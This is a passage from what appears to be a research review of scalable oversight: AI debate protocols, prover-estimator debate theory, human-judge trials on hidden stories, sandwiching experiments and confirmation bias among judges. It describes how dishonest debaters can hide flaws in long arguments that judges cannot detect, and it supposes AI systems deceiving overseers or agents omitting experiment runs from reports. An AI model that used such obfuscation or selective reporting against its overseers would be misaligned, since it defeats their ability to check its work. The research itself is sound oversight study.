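The honest debater knows that F is false, so there must be a flaw, but they can say only that each claim has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being the false one. They would have to check 512 claims to have an even chance of finding it. When Bob disputed Alice's count of the primes, he could count the primes in each half of the range himself to see which half was wrong, but the honest debater here has no way to choose which claim to dispute.

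The judge can't tell who is lying either, because a long honest argument can look the same as a dishonest one. Nearly every step the judge checks will be correct in both, and a liar opposing an honest argument can say that it must contain a mistake nobody can find. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments for some of their physics problems, one reached about 30 claims with less than half of it expanded. The two sides' probabilities for its most basic claims differed by at most four percentage points. To side with the honest debater, a judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which they thought was probably too much to ask.

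An honest expert may well find the liar's argument suspicious, and one reader suggested holding a debate about that suspicion. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but worried that the expert's reasons might be hard to defend to a layperson. Someone who has solved many physics problems may only be able to say that the approach feels messy. Experts can often be justifiably confident in an answer without being able to write out a step-by-step argument that a layperson could check.

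The 2018 theorem did not account for the problem because it assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, so an honest one could always find the false claim. Irving, Christiano and Amodei knew that real debaters would have limits, and Irving and others had raised the general difficulty years before the trials. They had hoped that AI debaters would understand a question well enough to find the flaw in an argument directly. The trials showed that people can often deliberately build arguments with a hidden flaw, in ordinary language, without the judge noticing anything odd.

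That evidence comes from a small group attacking its own protocol. Barnes said the group hadn't systematically shown the arguments to other experts, who might have found some of the flaws. Still, the rule is supposed to hold against any dishonest debater, so one trick that works is enough to show that it fails.

Barnes and Christiano had no remedy, and concluded that debate could be trusted only when an argument was small enough for a random search to find any flaw, or robust enough to be right despite a few flaws. Doubly-efficient debate, the 2023 scheme, avoids the problem by having the debaters write out the whole argument. For a large change to a code base, that would mean explaining how and why every piece of the code works.

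### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) builds on the idea of robust arguments. In its protocol, the honest opponent no longer has to find the flaw.

1. Alice, the prover, gives an answer, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely it is to be right.
2. Alice splits her case into subclaims.
3. Bob estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true.
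4. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high, too low or about right. She then splits that subclaim in turn, and Bob estimates the new pieces.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, a human judge settles the last subclaim.

Alice gains points in proportion to Bob's error if she names its direction correctly, and loses points if she names the wrong direction. Bob's score is the opposite of hers. In the earlier rounds, a program checks whether Bob's estimate for a claim is consistent with the estimates he then gives for its parts. In the last round, it compares his estimate with the human verdict.

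Suppose Alice presents ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. He also states that exactly one is false, so his estimates are consistent with his view that the argument as a whole fails. Alice picks a subclaim and says 90% is too low. She has a 90% chance of gaining 0.1 points because the subclaim is true, and a 10% chance of losing 0.9 because it is false. Her average gain is zero, even though Bob never finds the flaw.

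If Alice knew where the flaw was, she could beat these estimates. In the proof, Bob's strategy therefore draws on Alice's abilities, so that he can produce estimates she can't distinguish from the truth. For this he needs somewhat more computing power than she has, but not exponentially more in the length of the question.

### The stability assumption

An honest Alice needs protection too, because a dishonest Bob could cast a little doubt on everything she says. Her argument therefore has to be stable, meaning that small errors about its parts lead to only a small error about its conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable (ρ is the Greek letter rho) if it meets this condition for every ε:

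if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with studies of a drug. Suppose eight of twelve studies find that the drug works, and Alice claims that most of the studies favour it. Her claim fails only if at least two of the eight are wrong. If each of the eight has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that two or more are wrong is at most 20%, even if their errors are linked, so the ρ of this argument is 4.

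Now suppose Alice's argument is a chain of twelve steps that must all be correct. With a 5% chance of error at each step, the chance that the chain fails could be as high as 60%, so ρ is 12. For a chain of 1,000 steps, ρ is 1,000. Bob could then reject a sound argument while misjudging each step's chance of error by only a tenth of a percentage point, and Alice would gain almost nothing by correcting him on any one step.

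The main theorem has two halves. Let d be the number of times the debate moves to a smaller claim. If Alice is honest, has a ρ-stable argument and knows the answer to every subclaim in it, her expected score is at least

1/ρᵈ⁺¹

whatever Bob does. If she answers only a fraction c of the questions correctly, some Bob can hold her average score to

c/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

where η is a margin that Bob can shrink by using more computing power. With ρ = 4 and d = 2, an honest Alice expects at least 1/64 of a point per debate, while an Alice who is right half the time gets at most about 1/128. Honesty pays better, but developers would need many debates to see the difference, and more for each extra round.

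The limit on a dishonest Alice applies even if her argument is unstable, so obfuscation doesn't help her. But the protocol also rejects honest arguments that are unstable, because it can't distinguish them from false ones. OpenAI's honest physics arguments would probably be among them, since an error in any one of many claims could have undermined the whole argument. The new protocol therefore solves only part of the problem that Barnes and Christiano described, since it stops a dishonest debater from winning but doesn't help a judge recognise a correct argument that is long and unstable.

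How much this matters depends on the subject. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give computer-checked proofs for mathematical claims, which may depend on a single step, and use prover-estimator debate for claims that depend on many pieces of uncertain evidence. In the honesty project, Alice's conclusion would need to hold even if a few of the experiments were flawed.

There are other obstacles to using the protocol. The theorem shows that a suitable Bob exists, but the proof constructs him using the true answers, so training would have to find him some other way. The bound on his size contains the factor 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims in each split. That factor is 512 for three subclaims and more than a billion for ten, so Alice can only split a claim into a few parts at a time. The protocol also assumes that the human verdict in the last round is correct, and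 Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave systematic human error to future work.

The original preprint defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, or how likely one subclaim is to be true given the answers to others. This led to an error in the main theorem, which Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed. The July 2026 version, which lists them as co-authors, instead uses the probability of each subclaim by itself.

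### A repair that still needs human trials

AISI's agenda says that prover-estimator debate "has not been empirically tested" and asks researchers to test how well it works with human participants. It also asks for stability trials, in which experimenters make small changes to an oversight protocol's inputs and see how much the outcome changes.

No such trial with people seems to have appeared since. In the July 2026 version of the theory, practical experiments are still an open question, and the ones envisaged would use language models. Carro and colleagues used human judges in their October 2026 study, but their AI debaters argued for three fixed rounds, had to defend their assigned statements to the end, and gave no estimates for subclaims.

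A trial could return to the physics questions, with one expert splitting up the argument and another estimating the parts. The experimenters could then reword a subclaim, or change an estimate from 90% to 85%, to see whether the verdict changes. They would also learn whether people can estimate precisely enough. In OpenAI's honest arguments, the debaters sometimes disagreed only about whether a claim was 96% or nearly 100% certain, and many people may not be able to tell those apart.

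## Debates about a text the judge cannot read

Starting in 2022, a series of experiments with debates about stories supplied the accuracy figures that OpenAI's physics debates lacked. The questions came from *QuALITY* (2021), a dataset by Pang, Parrish and colleagues of multiple-choice questions about English texts that average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The debate experiments mostly used its science-fiction stories. People who had read the whole text wrote and checked the questions. Human readers get 93.5% of them right, but annotators working under tight time limits could answer only half, so skimming isn't enough.

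For a debate, the experimenters keep the right answer and a tempting wrong one. Each debater reads the story and argues for one of the answers, while the judge sees little or none of the story. This is called information asymmetry, because the debaters have read something the judge hasn't, though they may be no cleverer than the judge.

One question is what the alien ship in a story mainly cares about. The right answer is delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. The writer defending the wrong answer quoted the ship's worry that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged, and called this typical of bounty hunters. The quotation is real, but the story never mentions bounty hunters.

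### Judges with a few minutes to read

In the first trial, reported in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to argue for assigned answers in at most 500 characters, with one to three quotations from the story. The judges were 194 online workers, three to a question, who had 90 seconds to read what they could of the story.

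With the story alone, the workers were right between 62.5% and 70.2% of the time, depending on how the researchers had chosen the wrong answer. Adding the quotations raised this to between 72.3% and 74.0%. Adding the arguments as well brought no further improvement, with accuracy between 67.7% and 71.7%. Of 91 workers who answered a survey, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, some after finding them too misleading. The workers only picked an answer, so the trial has no data on calibration, meaning how well a judge's confidence matches their accuracy.

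The two writers on a question hadn't responded to each other, so the next trial added rebuttals. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired ten professional writers to attack the existing arguments. The judges were the top half of a pilot group, 16 people in all, and had up to five minutes with the story for each judgement. They could also abstain, and the payments made this the best choice for anyone less than 60% sure, a threshold later raised to 75%.

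| Best to abstain below | Judge had the story and | First judgement: right / wrong | Second judgement: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | quotations | 74.8% / 17.1% | 74.8% / 17.5% |
| 60% | quotations and arguments | 72.8% / 20.4% | 72.2% / 20.7% |
| 75% | quotations | 63.3% / 13.7% | 66.7% / 13.7% |
| 75% | quotations and arguments | 60.6% / 13.3% | 64.7% / 13.3% |

Judges who read arguments saw the rebuttals before their second judgement. Neither the arguments nor the rebuttals made a significant difference to accuracy. Under the first payment scheme, judges who read arguments were confidently wrong somewhat more often. The researchers rated a sample of the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average, so the arguments weren't obviously bad.

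### Human debaters and a hidden story

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, took the story away from the judge altogether. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation, which the software highlighted as genuine. The judge could question both sides, stated a probability for each answer after every round, and decided when to stop. There was no time limit, but each extra round cost the judge points:

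score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of times they chose to continue.

For comparison, the team ran consultancies in which the consultant had double the character limits and defended the wrong answer half the time. They also tried GPT-4 as debater and consultant, but all the judges were human.

| Setting | Sessions | Accuracy | Average rounds | Calibration error | Average score |
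|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 0.11 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 0.17 | −1.24 |
| AI debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 0.16 | −1.20 |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 0.17 | −1.16 |

Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so 0.11 means 11 percentage points. When judges of human debates were at least 95% sure of an answer, they were right only 88% of the time. A judge who immediately answered "50%" would have scored exactly −1, and human debate was the only setting in which the average judge scored higher than that.

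The ten-point advantage of human debate over human consultancy is statistically significant, though not by much (p = 0.04). The team introduced consultancy and the AI debaters partway through the study, so the mix of participants also differed between settings.

The judges' mistakes help explain the difference. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of all mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. When a consultant offers no evidence against their own answer, the judge can't tell whether any exists. In a debate, an opponent who has read the story can quote any such evidence. GPT-4 was less successful than the human consultants at misleading judges, who were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it defended the right one.

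### AI debaters chosen for persuasiveness

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tried to make AI debaters more convincing. For each turn, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 arguments, and a model that couldn't see the story picked the most persuasive. Debates lasted three rounds and could total at most 900 words. A program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the story.

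The team trained 30 human judges and kept 21, selecting them for agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations, without using the correct answers. In the main test, these judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions over four weeks.

| What the judge had | Human judges | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

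An AI judge that could read the whole story was right 92.5% of the time. Debate therefore closed about 60% of the gap in accuracy between guessing and reading the story, a fraction called the performance gap recovered. Human accuracy at guessing was measured on a separate set of 24 questions, because no judge could see the same story twice, so the 28-point gain for people is approximate. The human comparison between debate and consultancy used the same questions for both.

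People who judged debates were, if anything, too cautious. Keeping only verdicts with at least 75% confidence retained 65% of the questions and raised accuracy to 94%. Weighting the votes of up to six judges by confidence raised accuracy to between 95% and 98%. AI judges were consistently overconfident and favoured longer arguments. Weighting verdicts by confidence would therefore be safer with these people than with these models.

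Khan and colleagues also ran a tournament between 20 AI debaters of varying skill. The more persuasive the debaters were, the more often an AI judge found the right answer, because persuasiveness helped debaters more when they defended the truth than when they defended a falsehood. More persuasive consultants, by contrast, misled the judge more often. This matters because training on a judge's verdicts rewards persuasion. However, the models had already been trained to favour honesty, and a deceptive model might behave differently.

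### Why debate began to help

Michael and colleagues partly credit longer debates. A debater who may always face another round has less reason to lie, and in a third of the mistaken human debates the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after changing their mind. But when Khan and colleagues varied the number of rounds from one to six for AI judges, the judges did best after one or two. The number of rounds wasn't varied for human judges. Letting human judges question the debaters made no difference to accuracy.

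Debater skill is a better-supported explanation. Julian Michael told Quanta Magazine that the 2024 models were "good enough at debating that you could start to see some results". When Khan and colleagues replaced GPT-4-Turbo with two weaker debaters, human judges became less accurate. Picking the best of 16 arguments can't fully explain the higher accuracy. In the team's first pilot, human judges were at least 86% accurate with an ordinary version of GPT-4 that used no such selection, against 78% with GPT-4 in the 2023 trial. Better use of the text may account for some of the difference. In 2023, 35% of what the AI debaters quoted repeated earlier quotations, while Khan and colleagues told their debaters that repetition would gain them nothing.

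Quotations probably mattered most. AI judges did worst when debaters could only argue, better when they could argue and quote, and best when they could only quote. Any free text gave the dishonest side more room to mislead. Of 16 human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on the quotations, and in 67% of the debates that were judged wrongly, the honest side had chosen its quotations badly. The first 2022 trial had also found that quotations helped and arguments didn't.

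The baseline had also become easier to beat. In the second 2022 trial, judges who saw no arguments could search the story for five minutes and answered correctly about three-quarters of the time, which left debaters little to add. By 2024 the unaided judge had only the question and two possible answers. The later trials show that people can learn the contents of a hidden text from two biased readers. They don't contradict the earlier finding that people who can search the text themselves gain little from hearing the arguments.

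### When the judge can see everything

If debate mainly works by delivering evidence, its advantage should shrink when the judge already has the evidence. Khan and colleagues found early signs of this. When GPT-4 judged debates between copies of itself, it did worse on nine of ten standard benchmarks than a single model that answered directly. A weaker judge, Claude 2, gained nothing from GPT-4 debaters on questions that the judge and debaters could both read in full.

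Kenton and colleagues examined this more systematically, with Gemini Pro 1.5 as the debater and four AI models as judges. On three tasks with a hidden text, every judge except the weakest did better with debate than with consultancy or guessing. The weakest did no better with debate than by guessing. But every judge did better when it could read the text itself.

On tasks in mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, where nothing was hidden from the judge, debate still beat consultancy but had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. GPT-3.5 judged better with debate than alone, while Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse with debate, as did Gemini Pro 1.5, which had the same abilities as the debaters and so had little to learn from them. On questions with images, debate made no significant difference.

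The contrast suggests that part of the benefit in the QuALITY trials, though not necessarily all of it, came from access to evidence. Kenton and colleagues suspect that their judges' training had prepared them to answer questions directly, not to assess debates. If so, a judge with some practice might gain more. The result may also not hold for people, who outperformed AI judges in every condition Khan and colleagues tested. Carro and colleagues later had people judge debates without hidden text.

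### Was consultancy too easy to beat?

Much of the case for debate is that it outperforms consultancy, a comparison that Fabien Roger challenged in *Open consultancy* (2024). In consultancy, an adviser assigned a side at random argues for the wrong answer half the time. Roger proposed letting the AI system choose which answer to defend and training it to be as convincing as possible. If true answers are usually easier to argue for, the system will usually choose them. Roger argued that this could work even with a system that might be trying to deceive its overseers.

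Akbir Khan, who led the 2024 experiments with AI debaters, disagreed. An AI system can write a plausible case that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational. A judge who hears only one may accept it, but hearing both lets the judge compare them.

Kenton and colleagues tested Roger's idea by looking at the consultancies in which the consultant happened to defend the answer it would have chosen. That answer was right for 88% of the hidden-text questions, so a judge who always believed the consultant would have scored 88% and caught none of the errors. The real judges came close to this, because they tended to believe the consultant whether it was right or wrong. In the equivalent debates, judges did a little worse when the AI system had chosen correctly but much better when it had chosen wrongly. On the hidden-text tasks, judges were more accurate overall with a consultant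 defending its own choice than with debate.

Which protocol is better therefore depends on its purpose. Someone who wants a single answer from a mostly reliable system may do best to trust it. Catching errors matters more to a developer who trains on the judge's verdicts, because training would reward every mistake the judge missed.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) uses a different comparison, double consultancy, in which the judge hears from a separate consultant for each answer. In the one-turn version of both protocols, the judge reads one speech for each side, with no rebuttals. Before training, the judge was equally accurate under debate and double consultancy. After training, the judge was more accurate with models that had learned to win debates than with models that had learned to persuade as lone consultants. Since the two formats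 looked the same to the judge, the difference must have come from what the models had learned to write. This also answers the objection that debate does better only because the judge hears both sides.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* drops assigned positions. One model proposes an answer, and a critic may agree or disagree with it. The baseline is Roger's open consultancy. Adding the critic helped for three of five model pairs on code and logic problems that the AI judge could see in full.

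In the human trials, neither Michael and colleagues nor Khan and colleagues had people judge a consultant that chose its own side. Debate's ten-point lead in both studies is therefore over a consultant that was wrong half the time.

### From stories to expert work

The hidden story is much like one part of the honesty project, where the rater hasn't read the experiment logs. An opponent can therefore quote the runs the agent left out, and a program can check the quotations against the logs. The QuALITY trials give good reason to think this would help.

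Quotations can prove that something is in the logs but not that something is absent, just as no quotation could prove that the alien-ship story contains no bounty hunters. The judge has to infer absence from the other side's failure to quote a counterexample, and that inference is only safe if the other side has searched thoroughly. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story.

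Other disputes in the project would be about meaning, such as whether a test measures honesty or only politeness. The rater might read every line of the test and still not know whether the agent or its opponent is right. More accurate quotes wouldn't help much, because both sides already agree on what the test contains.

Story questions are also unusually easy to settle. In the 2023 human debates, judges saw an average of 3.5% of the story. Michael and colleagues didn't find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem, but a dishonest debater has little opportunity to build one when a few sentences can decide the question. Their judges also had almost no prior opinions, beginning 91% of debates with between 45% and 55% confidence in each answer. A rater who has worked on chatbots for years would probably not begin so undecided.

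The logic puzzles in the 2024 experiments come closer to the difficulty of expert work, because the judge had every premise and still had to reason correctly. Kenton and colleagues read 12 of these debates in which their strongest AI judge had chosen the wrong answer. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the winner's case. QuALITY can't be used to measure how often people would make such errors, because almost anyone who reads one of its stories can understand it.

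## Non-experts working with a chat assistant

Experimenters studying how people judge work they don't understand need a task that some people can do and others can't. Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) proposes a design called sandwiching, in which the AI model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. Only the experts can do the task reliably on their own. The non-experts try to match them by using the model and following an oversight method.

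*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the design with medical advice. A language model has learned from more medical research than any one doctor, but also from a lot of debunked research and bad advice on social media. People with no medical training try to get only sound advice from it, without asking a doctor or consulting the medical literature. Doctors evaluate the results at the end. The non-experts are in the position everyone will be in if AI systems outperform all experts, except that doctors can still tell them where they went wrong.

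The experts must stay out of the process until then, as Cotra stressed in reply to a comment. If developers could train the model on expert answers, the experiment would not test supervision without experts. Another commenter compared the problem to a business owner and a lawyer drawing up a contract. The owner knows what the contract is for but not the law, and the lawyer has the opposite problem. People have faced this difficulty for centuries, and the commenter doubted that they had found a good solution.

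### The first trial

Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic ran a simplified version. Answer keys took the place of the experts, and participants could only chat with the model, not retrain it. One task used MMLU, multiple-choice exam questions from school to professional level. The other used the QuALITY stories with a five-minute limit, too short to read a whole story. Ten people took part, five per task. Each answered 100 questions with the model's help and then a different 100 without it.

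| Who answered | Exam questions | Stories in five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| People with the model, votes weighted by confidence | 78% | 86% |
| Experts, or readers with no time limit (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People and the model together did better than either alone, a result called complementarity. On the exam questions, chatting with the model closed 55% of the gap between unaided people and experts, but only 40% of the gap between the model's own best result and experts. The 40% figure is the better measure of what the people contributed.

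The percentages come from four people per task. The team left out the best unaided participant in each group because these two scored 84% and 89% on their own, too high to count as the non-experts the design requires. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that leaving them out made it harder to see cases where the model was no help. They also showed participants the right answer after each question, which no real overseer would have. This feedback probably mattered little, since accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted work.

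Overconfidence was a bigger problem. The weighted vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the exam questions, but only 81% of those answers were right. Participants sometimes accepted false claims that sounded plausible because they knew too little to check them.

Their notes describe some sensible habits. They asked for facts and definitions before showing the model the question, presented each option as a separate true-or-false question, and reset the conversation between questions so that the model couldn't repeat itself. With the stories, they asked for quotations and looked them up.

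### A simpler explanation for the gain

*Confirmation bias*, which Gabriel Recchia and six co-authors presented at the AAAI conference in January 2026, casts doubt on whether these habits caused the improvement on the exam questions. The team reanalysed the original transcripts and found that people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong. Accuracy was highest when they sent no messages, and lower when they had reset the conversation at least once. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern.

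The team suggests that participants often answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and a person knows the answers to 30, independently of which ones the model gets right. The person answers those 30 and copies the model on the other 70, of which it gets 42 right. Together they score 72, even though the person hasn't assessed any arguments.

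If the model is right 95% of the time, the same strategy is right 96.5% of the time, so the gain shrinks from 12 points to 1.5. If the model already knows everything the person knows, the gain is zero. A developer who took the original 12 points as evidence of good oversight would be relying on a gain that disappears as models improve.

The transcripts don't prove that questioning the model was useless. People probably talk longest about questions that are hard for both them and the model, which would produce the same pattern. The explanation also doesn't cover the stories, where the number of messages was unrelated to accuracy and nobody knew the answers beforehand. With the stories, the model could read the whole text at once and people could check its quotations.

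### Two experiments on harder questions

*Confirmation bias* then ran trials on topics that participants would know little about. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, and each had two possible answers. The researchers chose questions so that the model was right exactly 75% of the time, and told participants only that it was right most of the time.

In the preliminary experiment, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each, before and after chatting with GPT-3.5. They received the tips from the 2022 trial. Half also read the model's arguments for both answers before the chat, much like a debate without rebuttals. Participants were right 55% of the time before the chat and 71% after it, significantly below the model's 75%. Those who read the arguments scored 73%, and the others 69%.

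The arguments helped when the model was wrong, according to an analysis the team hadn't planned. However, people who read them did worse on a measure that penalises misplaced confidence.

The main experiment gave people more time and better pay. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they read an answer written by GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes researching online without using other AI systems. One question asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". The two options differed in a single word, which GPT-4 translated as "cry" in one and "scream" in the other.

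Half the freelancers also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. For the Lojban sentence, the first was to look up the exact meaning of the word GPT-4 had chosen.

| Group | People | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer and online research | 106 in both groups together | 74% |
| The same, with GPT-4's research questions | | 73% |
| Online research only | 10 | 73% |
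| GPT-4's answers accepted every time | none | 75% |

The difference between the two main groups isn't significant. In the first wave of 67 people, those with the research questions did slightly worse. In the second wave, when participants were offered $15 for each right answer, the groups did not differ significantly. Experts later reviewed the research questions for the twelve problems GPT-4 had got wrong, and judged only 39% of them likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. The result is therefore better evidence about poor guidance than about guidance in general.

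The group of ten had no AI help and wasn't part of the random assignment. Two of its members scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106, and two others scored 50% and 58%. The group is so small that its average is only a rough guide. Still, people who had both GPT-4's answer and 20 minutes of research seem to have done no better than they would have with either one alone.

### Why research made people surer of wrong answers

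The freelancers stated their confidence before seeing GPT-4's answer, after reading it, and again after their research. On average, the research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though the increase was smaller than when it was right.

Their notes suggest a reason. Many people treated finding nothing against the answer as a sign that it was right. One found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and felt almost certain of a wrong answer. Another struggled with a legal question and went along with the AI because it was usually right.

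Finding no mistake in an answer is some evidence that it is right, and the evidence is stronger if the search was likely to expose a mistake. Suppose a judge gives an answer a 75% chance of being right, and 20 minutes of research would expose 40% of wrong answers without ever casting doubt on a right one. If the judge finds no mistake, their confidence should rise to 83%. The research will miss six wrong answers in ten, and the judge's confidence in the other four should fall to zero. Average confidence in wrong answers should therefore drop from 75% to 50%.

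In the experiment it went up. This fits confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and someone who confirms a few of them may feel surer of the conclusion even if it doesn't follow. In the honesty project, a rater might check that the charts match the data and that the cited papers exist, and feel reassured about the report, when its real fault is that the agent discarded some runs.

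Another possibility is that ordinary web pages are misleading on those twelve questions. To rule this out, experimenters could randomly assign some people to research the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answer, then compare how often each group settles on the wrong answer.

### The deference baseline

In both experiments, participants would have scored higher by accepting every answer the model gave. Any oversight method should have to beat this baseline, which costs nothing. First-wave freelancers earned at least $840 each, and their answers were on average slightly less accurate than the model's.

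Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 questions with two options each, so that a person who always defers scores 80. Another person overrules 20 answers at random. The model was right on about 16 of these, so this person loses 16 points, gains 4 and ends up with 68. A third person overrules 20 answers that look suspicious, 12 of which really are wrong, and ends up with 84. In general,

change in accuracy = f × (h − m)

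where f is the share of answers the person changes, h is how often the person is right on those answers and m is how often the model is right on them. The person doesn't have to be better than the model overall, only on the answers they change. With two options, this means that more than half of the answers they overrule must be wrong. With four options the bar is higher, because they may replace one wrong answer with another.

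The more accurate a model is, the fewer of its answers a person can be right to overrule. If the model answers 98 of 100 questions correctly, someone who overrules 20 answers can score at most 82, even if they catch both errors.

In the preliminary experiment, GPT-3.5's original answer was wrong on 192 of the 768 questions, and participants got 72 of those right. But their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they also missed about 100 questions the model had answered correctly, so they were right in only about four in ten of the cases where their result differed from the model's. The 72 successes also overstate their skill. In 20 of them, the model gave the right answer during the chat, and in only 40 of them participants noticed a contradiction in its replies or used them to work out the answer.

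*Confirmation bias* cites similar results from a 2024 review of 106 experiments, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger, but better than the people alone when the people were stronger.

A method meant to improve accuracy must at least make judges more accurate than they would be if they always deferred to the model. But, as with open consultancy, judges can score well overall and still miss the model's errors. Experimenters therefore need to report both overall accuracy and how often judges are right when the model is wrong. Showing people arguments for both answers looks promising on the second measure.

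The team knew of no published trial in which a protocol with human judges had beaten open consultancy with a frontier model as the consultant. It also warned that its null results cover only simple methods and are weak evidence about scalable oversight in general. It didn't test debates with rebuttals, and expert judges might be less easily swayed.

### Sandwiching when models outperform experts

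The original design needs experts who are better than the model, and such experts are getting harder to find. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who could use several AI models with novices who had only the internet. Those with the models were about four times as accurate. They also beat experts on three of the four question sets experts had tried, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI help. Yet the models alone often did better than the novices using them, so deferring to the models would have been a strong strategy here too. Better models have since come out.

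One way to keep the design is to weaken the non-experts instead of looking for stronger experts. A commenter on Cotra's post suggested giving capable people too little time or withholding some of the facts. The five-minute limit on the QuALITY stories restricted time in this way. But a method that helps a hurried reader may not help a layperson who doesn't understand a surgical case.

Researchers can also start from a known answer. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) studied people who want a website but can't specify it properly. They wrote detailed requirements based on real websites and treated each set as a user's hidden preferences. An AI system then asked the user a series of simple multiple-choice questions and drafted a specification. With GPT-5, the drafts met 67% of the requirements, compared with 50% after an ordinary chat.

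The method did not need an expert who could outperform GPT-5, because the experimenters had fixed the right answer in advance. However, in most of the tests the user was played by another AI model with full access to the hidden requirements, whereas real clients may not know what they want until they see it. The method also measures whether a specification matches someone's wishes, which is easier to settle in advance than whether a research conclusion is true.

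Cotra hoped that a method that worked in several domains and for people of differing ability would keep working once models slightly surpassed the best humans. The exam questions show why it might not, because a gain that depends on what people already know will shrink as models learn more. Experimenters can check for this by repeating a trial with stronger and stronger models on questions that still have reliable answers. If people with the model stop outperforming the model alone while it still makes mistakes, the method no longer improves accuracy.

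## Debates before judges who begin with a wrong belief

Judges in the story debates began with almost no opinion on the answer, but someone overseeing real work may begin with a wrong one. If many judges share a wrong belief, a dishonest debater only has to agree with them. Two teams have tested whether debate corrects such judges, and both asked people what they believed before showing them any arguments.

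### Contested claims about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, surveyed 650 people in the United States and picked 68 of them as judges. Half held mainstream views about COVID-19, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

The judges had to decide whether claims were true, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral aerosols than surgical ones. The 121 claims came from a dataset whose compilers had checked them against scientific articles. In a debate, one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued that the claim was true and another that it was false. The debate lasted three rounds, and the judge could question both copies. In a consultancy, a single copy argued for a side chosen at random. The AI systems could cite both reliable sources and misinformation,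 and the judges had no access to either.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate finished ten points ahead overall, which is statistically significant. Among sceptics the gap was under five points and could be chance.

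Consultancy did badly because the consultants were persuasive on either side. Judges who began with the wrong answer changed their minds 75% of the time when the consultant argued for the right one, and judges who began with the right answer gave it up 51% of the time when the consultant argued against it.

Judges' confidence also became more informative after debates. The team measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's stated confidence in an answer and 1 if the answer was right or 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better, and a judge who always says 50% scores 0.25. The score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy.

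The ten-point lead may overstate the effect of debate. All 68 judges did the consultancies first. The team then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. They weren't noticeably more accurate before the arguments began, but they had practice and may have been better at weighing arguments.

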